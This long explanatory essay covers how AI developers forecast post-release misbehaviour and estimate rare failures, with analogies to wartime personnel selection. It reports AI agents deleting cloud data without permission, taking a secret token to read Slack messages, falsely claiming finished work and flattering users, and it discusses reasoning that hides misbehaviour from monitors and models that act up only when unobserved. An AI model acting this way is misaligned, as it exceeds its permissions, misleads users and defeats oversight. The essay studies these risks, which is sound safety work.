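Only the developer has its users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested what an outsider could do by repeating the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat still identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, about as often as an assessment centre with an r of .37 picks the better of two people.

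In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied five OpenAI models and found a correlation of .65 between the WildChat rates and the real rates across all categories and models. They also ranked the five models separately within each category, which is closer to ranking people on one outcome, and found an average rank correlation of .57. That is a respectable figure, but it comes from five models by one company, all of them already in use.

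WildChat was a poor basis for forecasts where agents' work matters most. In six categories that involve tools or longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of .97. A model's behavior in ordinary conversations may therefore help predict its behavior in a crisis. But Sheahan and Carroll caution that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as giving in too easily to users or making things up, in which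 case the agreement is only weak evidence about behavior in a crisis.

### The forecasts since then

A single study of one company's chatbot needs repeating, and OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates. OpenAI had promised only a rough guide, but nobody could find out how accurate it was, because by the time of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with that model's actual behavior. By contrast, AT&T could check predictions that were years old because reaching middle management still meant the same thing.

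OpenAI now runs the old and new models through the same past conversations and forecasts the difference, so that faults affecting both equally cancel out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content and roughly 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. It also forecast that the model would make fewer false claims of finished work and conceal uncertainty slightly less often. OpenAI tested each category separately at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. If nothing had changed, twenty such tests would produce about two false alarms on average.

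One forecast about agents has some support from real use. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. But some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so employees were already using a version of the model when OpenAI made the forecast.

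The forecast for Astra was favourable. Over 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The difference between the two models is too large to be due to chance, and Astra's count was about 57% lower when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test.

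The way misbehaviour is measured may explain part of the fall. OpenAI's monitor flags misbehaviour based on the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. A model that misbehaves just as often but writes less about it would receive fewer flags. Williams and colleagues had warned that their method depends on models continuing to reveal their intentions in writing.

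### Conversations nobody has had yet

Williams and colleagues included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded the company's business customers, everyone who builds products on its models, and conversations with attached files. The first two groups are the most likely to have a model handle an organisation's money or records, so the main results provide little evidence about how models behave when the stakes are high. The coding simulations come closer to high-stakes use, but they involve OpenAI's employees, who are not typical users.

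The simulation also stops after one reply. In real use, people respond to what the new model writes, so a conversation can reach situations it would never have reached with the old model. Simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, which suggests that stopping after one matters little for ordinary chat. It probably matters more for an agent that works for hours and builds on its own earlier mistakes.

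Most importantly, past conversations contain only what people asked of past models. When a developer gives a model new tools, or the model can do work that nobody would have trusted to its predecessor, people start to use it in ways that past conversations don't cover. AT&T's assessors, by contrast, were predicting careers in a company whose jobs they knew. The GPT-5 models in the study were fairly similar to one another, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a large jump in what models can do.

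## Why have AI systems behaved differently after release than in testing?

Williams and colleagues could measure their error because they had predicted a rate for each kind of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Developers release most models without such a forecast. A developer sees nothing alarming in its tests and releases the model, and people then find behaviour that the tests did not reveal. Evidence on why this happens comes mainly from developers' post-mortems and from tests by outsiders. One of the fullest accounts concerns an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

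### A flattering update to ChatGPT

GPT-4o was then one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company checked its updates. It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests looked mainly for harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what they called "vibe checks". OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how they used it.

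The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that the model had become more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

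None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that research had not become part of the release process.

OpenAI also had a warning from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model because its quantitative results were good, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

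The A/B test results deserved less weight than they got, because the test was not independent of the training. In this kind of training, several sources, called reward signals, provide scores for a model's replies, and the kinds of reply that score well become more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test results were partly based on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that flatter them, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then improves its test results. Corporate assessment centres have a similar weakness when assessors and bosses like the same manner in the people they rate.

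OpenAI's explanation also centres on users' ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The post-mortem adds that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of a user's earlier conversations also made the flattery worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Confirming it would require retraining the model with one change left out at a time to see when the flattery disappeared.

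### Users whom the tests left out

OpenAI also pointed to a change in how people used ChatGPT. They were asking it for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, and the company had not made this a main focus of its safety work. Flattery does a good deal more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. This change in use resembles what happened to the OSS recruits who ended up in posts nobody had assessed them for.

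Medical telephone calls show in more detail what users bring. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company Hippocratic AI learned from more than 115 million live interactions between patients and Polaris, its system for talking to patients by telephone. Researchers commonly test medical models on exam-style questions written as clean text, but patients on the phone hesitate, answer indirectly, switch languages mid-call and have other people talking in the background.

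The company found that many apparent reasoning errors began with the system mishearing speech. It had misheard the name of a medicine, swapped two digits in a vital sign or mistaken somebody else's voice for the patient's. Better reasoning does not solve this, and may just make a model "more fluent at rationalizing incorrect inputs". By the company's figures, Polaris still has an error rate of 7.3% in recognising medical speech, against 12.8% for GPT-4o. Even a very hard written exam does not test for these errors.

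Hippocratic AI sells the system and has call data that its competitors lack, so it has an interest in arguing that exam scores are not enough. But its explanation is specific and easy to check, because anyone can play a model a noisy recording and compare the reply with its reply to a clean transcript.

Language can make a similar difference. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on a test of seven AI services that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the American midterm elections. When the researchers asked in Spanish about voting, 32% of the replies were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A developer that tested only in English would have found these problems less than half as often as Spanish speakers did.

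*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) compares such failures with the side effects of medicines. Some harms appear only when doctors prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, or to kinds of patient whom the trials hardly covered. The paper calls these harms nearly impossible to anticipate and concludes that developers must keep monitoring AI systems after release. It is right about monitoring, but the comparison makes some foreseeable failures seem unpredictable. Noisy telephone lines and Spanish-speaking voters are easy to foresee, and a developer can test for both before release. The comparison fits better when people find a use that did not exist before the model.

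### Systems that changed after the test

A test result describes a system at one time, and developers can change the system quickly. The nonprofit States United tested how well AI services answered voters' questions. In September and October 2025 it collected 497 replies across six states, 216 from Google AI and 281 from ChatGPT. Around 2 February 2026, during the study, Google AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that the change was uneven and seemed more pronounced for questions about elections. The new replies contained no guidance and did not consistently recommend official state websites.

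Whether this made the product better depends on the measure. A list of links contains few statements that could be false, so it would do better on a test of factual errors, but voters might learn where to find official information less often. Either way, the replies from the autumn no longer matched what voters were seeing in February.

When the researchers asked Google AI why its output had changed, the response gave the purpose as improving accuracy and also described the change as a way to make AI search easier to earn money from. This is weak evidence of Google's reasons. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' accounts of their own behaviour were almost useless for predicting it, and there is even less reason to expect accurate accounts of their makers' business decisions.

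The GPT-4o episode also shows that a small change can greatly alter a model's behavior. OpenAI says that the new standing instructions it wrote on the Sunday night removed much of the harm before it replaced the model. If a few paragraphs of instructions can make a model much less sycophantic within hours, different instructions could presumably make it more sycophantic, so a developer that edits the instructions after testing should test again.

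### When the tested version is not the product

People who use an AI product seldom deal with a model alone. The developer adds instructions, search tools, filters and notices, and sometimes other models that check the first one's work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a safeguard may never have faced a test with the permissions and components that the deployed system has. The difference can be very large. Polaris surrounds its main conversation model with more than thirty supervising models, as well as software that checks, for instance, whether an appointment the system has promised is really in the calendar. Mukherjee and colleagues report these error rates:

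| Task | Main model alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Medications | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Passing a call to a human | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Booking appointments | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Filling in forms | 15.0% | 0.5% |

Based on these figures, a test of the main model alone would have put the product's error rates 30 to 310 times too high. The figures come from the company that sells the system, and other products may have much weaker checks. A test can also put error rates too low if the product gives the model tools that it did not have in the test. A software mismatch may also explain why OpenAI's forecast of "calculator hacking" was far too low.

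The same problem can affect tests of how chatbots answer voters' questions. In the test Gardner reports, researchers gave the AI services common searches from Google's autocomplete, word for word. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave outdated or wrong answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

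Readers of such figures need to know whether the testers questioned the public chatbot or the model behind it. A developer interface lets programmers send text to the model from their own software, without going through the chatbot.

Some election safeguards are part of the chatbot, not the model. In early 2024 Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to the Claude chatbot would bring up a notice sending American users to TurboVote, a site run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. The company's reason, quoted in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, was that it did not train the model often enough to provide up-to-date information. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that information from Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and polling places was now live in ChatGPT. A programmer who sends questions directly to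 the model may get neither the notice nor the information.

How much this matters depends on the safeguard. If the developer interface lacks only a notice beside the answer, a model could make the same mistakes there as in the chatbot, and a test through the developer interface would correctly measure how often its answers are wrong. But the test would miss the link to correct information that chatbot users also see. To measure the difference, somebody would have to ask the same questions through both on the same day and record everything on the screen.

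A fault confined to the developer interface could still do harm, because other companies build products on such interfaces. Their customers may not get the safeguards that the AI developer adds to its own chatbot.

Other tests of election answers gave different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. In the test for Innovating for the Public Good, only 5.1% of answers across all types of question contained a clear factual error. The tests covered different questions and different sets of chatbots, and an incomplete answer is much less serious than a false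 one. A developer's forecast of how often its model would mislead voters could therefore have looked accurate or badly wrong, depending on which count it was compared with.

### What the "evaluation gap" means

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They observe that test scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

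Researchers give three main reasons why AI systems have behaved differently after release than in testing. First, many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. For instance, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly using a shortcut that would not help it in practice. Second, good benchmark scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Third, nobody can think of every way a widely used system might fail. Researchers have got round models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

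Their evidence for the second reason includes an experiment that resembles the GPT-4o case. Researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only in use, but the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that benchmarks can miss such errors. The researchers found the errors in a study, so a developer could have found them before release by asking the same questions.

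They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous replies "across more than 300,000 real interactions". The description fits *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, for which 5,969 nurses and 265 doctors tested Hippocratic AI's healthcare system. If this is the study they mean, "real" is misleading, because the clinicians were playing a part. Hippocratic AI describes the interactions as 307,038 test calls by clinicians it had hired.

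On this reading, the study is evidence of a gap between two kinds of test, because exam-style questions missed faults that thousands of nurses found over the telephone. This is a problem for developers who rely on benchmarks, but it also suggests that a large, realistic exercise can find many of these faults without putting patients at risk. The study does not show how many further faults appeared when real patients called.

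The case for an evaluation gap is therefore strongest when the tests are standard benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues also reviewed only evidence published before December 2025, so they could not include OpenAI's later forecasts from replayed conversations.

### Failures without a denominator

Cases like these can show that a particular kind of mistake happens, but not how often, because nobody has counted the releases that went as the tests suggested. When a model behaves as its developer expected, newspapers rarely report it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the one that made the model flatter users is well known because it went wrong. Far fewer people know that OpenAI accurately forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools.

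Lessons drawn only from failures can also mislead. The GPT-4o case alone can't show whether a developer should hold back a model whenever expert testers feel uneasy. Suppose a company makes 20 updates and one turns out badly. Its testers felt uneasy about that one, but also about 6 of the 19 good ones. Stopping whenever they felt uneasy would have prevented the failure but also held back six good updates. That trade-off might be worthwhile, but the company can't judge it from a post-mortem of the bad update. It would need a record of what the testers said about all 20.

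Publicly known failures also probably overrepresent faults in popular chatbots that anyone can recognise. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, and OpenAI recognised the problem within three days. But if a model made errors in one company's accounts, they might go unnoticed for months, and the company might prefer not to publish what it found.

The causes that developers name also warrant some caution. A missing test is an easy thing to blame, because the developer can add the test and announce that it has solved the problem. Admitting that it saw a warning and went ahead with the release is harder. OpenAI did admit this, which makes that part of its account more believable than blaming only a gap in its tests would have been.

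Large outside tests partly solve the problem of the missing denominator. The voting study counted correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it could report error rates, but only for systems already released. Judging whether testing had failed would also require knowing whether each developer had tested the same kinds of question before release and what error rate it had expected.

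## Can testing rule out rare and severe failures?

Researchers could measure how often chatbots made errors about voting because the errors were common. When the stakes are high, the failures that matter most are usually much rarer. Few officers break down, and an AI agent may leak a password only once in a million sessions. When a test looks for something so rare, most of the alarms it raises are false. If it finds no failures, it may have been too small to catch one.

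### Screening recruits for breakdown

In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen showed that using a fairly accurate test can cause more mistakes than using no test. Whether it does depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the group being tested. The OSS's Medical Branch recorded 52 psychiatric breakdowns severe enough to take someone off duty. About 20,000 people served in the OSS, so the base rate was about 0.26%.

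Imagine a test that catches 90% of the people who will break down and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Of 10,000 recruits, 26 will break down, and the test catches about 23 of them. It also flags about 499 of the 9,974 who would have coped. The chance that a flagged recruit will really break down is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, s the share of true cases that the test catches and f the share of other people it wrongly flags. Here that comes to 4.5%. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would make about 500 mistakes, compared with 26 if he accepted everybody. He might still want the test if recruits were plentiful and one breakdown could get a whole team killed, but he would lose about 21 sound recruits for each breakdown he prevented. To make a flag right even half the time, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 0.23% of sound recruits instead of 5%.

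The OSS staff thought their figures showed some success at this. Two of the 2,372 people assessed at Station S broke down, as did seven of the 3,071 assessed at Station W. The other 43 breakdowns occurred among the roughly 14,600 people whom neither station had assessed, a rate of 0.29%. At that rate, about seven of Station S's people and nine of Station W's would have broken down. Station W's result is consistent with chance, but a result as good as Station S's would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The details of Station S's two cases also count in its favour. It had rejected one of the men, whom the OSS kept anyway, and had passed the other on condition that his instructors watch him closely.

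The comparison is still weak. With two more breakdowns, Station S's result would have been unremarkable. Its 2,372 people include the candidates it rejected, few of whom went on to dangerous work. Only about half of all the people assessed went overseas, and if a larger share of the unassessed did, that alone would have led to more breakdowns among them. Many of the unassessed had also served for longer, since assessment began only in December 1943. But Station S assessed many of the people bound for work behind enemy lines, which should have raised its number of breakdowns. Even if the station prevented five breakdowns, it probably rejected nearly 600 people for various reasons, and fewer than one in a hundred of them would have broken down.

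British researchers looked up the War Office Selection Board records of 89 officers who had later broken down. *The validation of the selection of male British army officers* (Dobson, 1991) summarises the results from Vernon and Parry. The boards had given these men much the same final grades as other officers, and the presidents and Military Testing Officers had thought no worse of them. The psychiatrists had written more adverse reports on these men than on other candidates, but had still recommended accepting 71% of them. The psychologists, who did not interview the candidates, had recommended accepting only 52%, but they were harsher on candidates in general.

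Of the officers who broke down, 14% had low intelligence ratings, compared with 6% of other officers. Rejecting everyone with a low rating would have prevented about one breakdown in seven. But if 1% of officers break down, only about 2.3% of the men rejected would have done so, and the rest would have coped. The study can't show how many breakdowns the boards prevented, because they had already turned away the candidates who looked most fragile. Among the men they accepted, the final grade did not predict who would break down.

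### What a clean record proves

AI developers can run far more trials than the OSS could, but people use a released model far more often than any tester can. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day.

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

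(1 − p)ⁿ = .05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of .05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures in a billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million, yet it would occur about 100 times in a billion. A tester would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Replaying past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, makes the trials more realistic but does not reduce the number needed.

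But developers often report a clean record as a rate of zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". They cite, for example, a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, the true rate could still be about one in 930.

False alarms from an automated grader also matter much more when failures are this rare. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, a test of a million conversations produces about 100 false alarms, which people can check by hand. If a billion conversations after release include 100 real failures, the grader would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations even if it caught every failure.

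### Making failures common enough to count

Some rare failures happen by chance. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse the same request a thousand times and give a harmful answer once. Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

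The automated judge's mistakes could account for part of this rise. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. But the judge must have wrongly flagged Olmo's replies less often than that, because it flagged at least one reply to only 17.9% of requests.

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, sample replies from that version, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves too often. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

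estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

The sum includes only the harmful replies among the k sampled. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, the unsafe version gives one once in 10, and each harmful reply is a thousand times more likely under the unsafe version. Of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as a thousandth, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. If the tester had sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, there would have been only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful reply. Angell and colleagues found that the shortcut matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the replies.

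The unsafe version has to fail in all the ways that the original model does. Otherwise, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the estimate can be too low or far too high. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each once in 20,000 replies, but the unsafe version makes the first common and produces the second only once in 10 million. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain only the first kind of failure, so the estimate will be half the true rate, with no sign that anything is missing. If the second kind did turn up once, it would count 500 times and push the estimate to 100%.

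Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by training the unsafe version to produce the failure often while staying fairly close to the original. They tested their method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In one set of tests, for events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. With the small model GPT-2, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That estimate is rough, but direct sampling would have needed millions of replies to find anything. However, the events in these tests were easy to define and check, such as whether a particular word fragment appears. It is much harder to score whether an agent has done something catastrophic. The larger of the two models tested also had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

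One of the models Reichherzer and colleagues studied had learned in safety training to write code that compares secret passwords without its running time revealing anything about them. Sometimes the model failed and wrote an ordinary comparison instead, but so rarely that 2,000 runs usually contained no failures. The researchers reversed the change that safety training had made to the model's word probabilities, then kept pushing in the same direction, past the point where the training was undone, until the failure became common. They measured the failure rate there and extrapolated back to estimate the rate for the trained model.

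In one illustration, 124 of 1,024 runs failed (12%) at a setting five and a half steps from the trained model. If each step back toward the trained model cut the failure rate fivefold, the trained model's rate would be about 1.7 in 100,000. If each step cut it sixfold, the rate would be about 0.6 in 100,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the slope, meaning how much the rate falls per step. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the slope from the probabilities of the words in the failed replies. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated failure rates of about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled runs, but it needs full access to the model before and after safety training.

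In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, without using an unsafe version. They pause at intervals and focus more of the sampling on partial replies for which the model's internal signals suggest that a failure is coming.

These methods mostly estimate the risk of a given request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. To estimate the overall risk in use, a developer therefore also has to know which requests people will make and how they will word them.

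### Forecasting from the worst queries

Finding rare dangerous requests is harder than finding rare replies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that importance sampling over requests often finds no request that triggers the rarest events, so it estimates their probability as zero.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate each test query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad behaviour on a given try. This gives them useful information even when no test query has produced the behaviour yet. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest:

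ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to forecast floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top of the range. The researchers forecast the most dangerous of n queries by extending this line to the point where the share is 1/n.

An invented example shows how fast the risk can grow with more queries. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The line then predicts that one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about one in 460, and one in 100,000 will have a probability of at least about one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but a user who found the worst of 100,000 queries could get one within a few dozen tries.

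Jones and colleagues tested this with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which implies that the forecasts outside the factor of ten were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, though many of these concerned tiny probabilities. Angell and colleagues have since used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities, which Jones and colleagues had mostly approximated by the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword.

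The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on toxic prompts from WildChat, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low.

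A small test can miss rare attacks that later appear in deployment. In one example, users played a game in which they tried to get a password out of a model, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the results of ordinary prompts cannot predict the effect of an attack unlike any of them.

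Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and about 60. But a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In an early version of the password game, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers then blocked training changes that would make the model riskier. The training could also teach a model to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. They checked for one such problem, leaks later in the reply, and found none in 8,064 sampled replies from each trained model.

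### Failures that come together

The 3/n formula requires independent trials, but testers often write a few scenarios and generate many variations of each. Suppose 1,000 trials consist of ten scenarios with 100 variations each, and the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario. The tester has effectively run ten trials, so the highest plausible failure rate is about 26%, rather than the 0.3% the formula gives for 1,000 independent trials.

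Failures after release are also correlated. Suppose a bank employs 1,000 clerks, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of falling for a certain fraud. On average one clerk will fall for it, and there is practically no chance that ten will. If the bank replaces them with 1,000 copies of a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of being vulnerable, the average is still one. But either all the copies are vulnerable or none are, and a criminal who finds the weakness can exploit it in every copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who reached a similar conclusion about institutions that all rely on one model.

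Shared faults also weaken safety checks. If two checkers each miss one dangerous act in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If the second checker is a copy of the first, both may miss the same one in 1,000. Using different models only partly solves this problem. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

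*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect in software. AI agents from several companies wrote programs to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Forty-eight programs passed an initial screen of 200 cases, and the researchers then ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same pattern in 1986 with programs written by 27 people. In both experiments, many of the shared failures came from a few difficult parts of the task, so the problem is not specific to AI.

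Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen to less than one per million. A developer who assumed this independence and multiplied the separate failure rates together would have made the system look hundreds of times safer than it was.

### Failures that wait for a cue

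A model might also behave well until its input contains a particular cue. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies cues that are rare in testing but common in use. It proves that, in the worst case, the expected error of any risk estimate based on randomly chosen tests cannot fall below a minimum proportional to (1 − ε)ᵐ, where ε is the chance that a test contains the cue and m is the number of tests. If one test in 100,000 contains the cue, 10,000 tests lower this minimum by only about 10%, and lowering it by 95% takes about 300,000 tests.

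The proof doesn't show that real models have such cues. But a model that misbehaved only when it was sure it wasn't being tested would have one, and that cue might be something testers can't produce, such as a payment that has really reached a bank. In that case ε is zero and extra tests make no difference. Importance sampling might correctly estimate that the model almost never misbehaves on the tested requests, but that estimate would not apply to requests with the cue. Extrapolation also fails if none of the test queries brings the model closer to the behaviour.

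Testers can include cues they suspect could trigger failures, which is far more efficient than waiting for those cues to turn up at random. For cues nobody has thought of, Srivastava recommends safeguards that do not depend on testing alone, including limits built into the system and monitoring after release. If a bank's payment software won't let an agent send more than $1,000 without a human signature, the bank has limited the damage from each unauthorised payment, even if it doesn't know what might trigger one.

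## What makes an assessment predict better?

At the end of the war, the OSS staff didn't know whether their system had worked, but they were fairly sure how they would change it. Most of their recommendations were about the jobs and the follow-up rather than the exercises. Later research on people tested some of this advice. AI developers follow parts of it, mostly without finding out whether it improves their forecasts.

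### Studying the job first

The staff wanted assessors to study an organisation for several months before designing any tests. The assessors would break each job into its tasks and note what made the conditions hard to bear, such as tropical heat, danger or an incompetent boss. They would ask each unit to name its six most effective and six least effective people, explain its choices, and say whom it had dismissed. They would use the answers to list the qualities to test. The staff's sample list for someone teaching guerrillas in China to use mortars had 17 items, including the ability to explain how a mortar works and tolerance of criticism and slow promotion.

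The staff advised against the three-day programme if an organisation could not spare the time for this. They guessed that about two in every hundred people they assessed had failed because the assessors did not know enough about the work, or because the OSS gave the person a different job from the one they were assessed for. That would be a quarter to a third of all the failures. But the companies that later ran assessment centres knew far more about their jobs than the OSS did, and their centres predicted about as well as the wartime programmes.

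The British Army's Regular Commissions Board, which took over from the wartime boards, shows what can happen without such a study. Its stated purpose was to find men who could command a platoon in battle after training, but Dobson notes that nobody had based its list of qualities on an objective analysis of that job. Among officers he studied in the 1980s, the board's grades correlated .24 with results at Sandhurst, the Army's officer academy, but only .03 with results on the infantry's course for platoon commanders, the closest available measure of what the board was meant to predict. Only 130 men in the sample took that course, so the true correlation could be as high as .20, and the board may have done no worse there than elsewhere.

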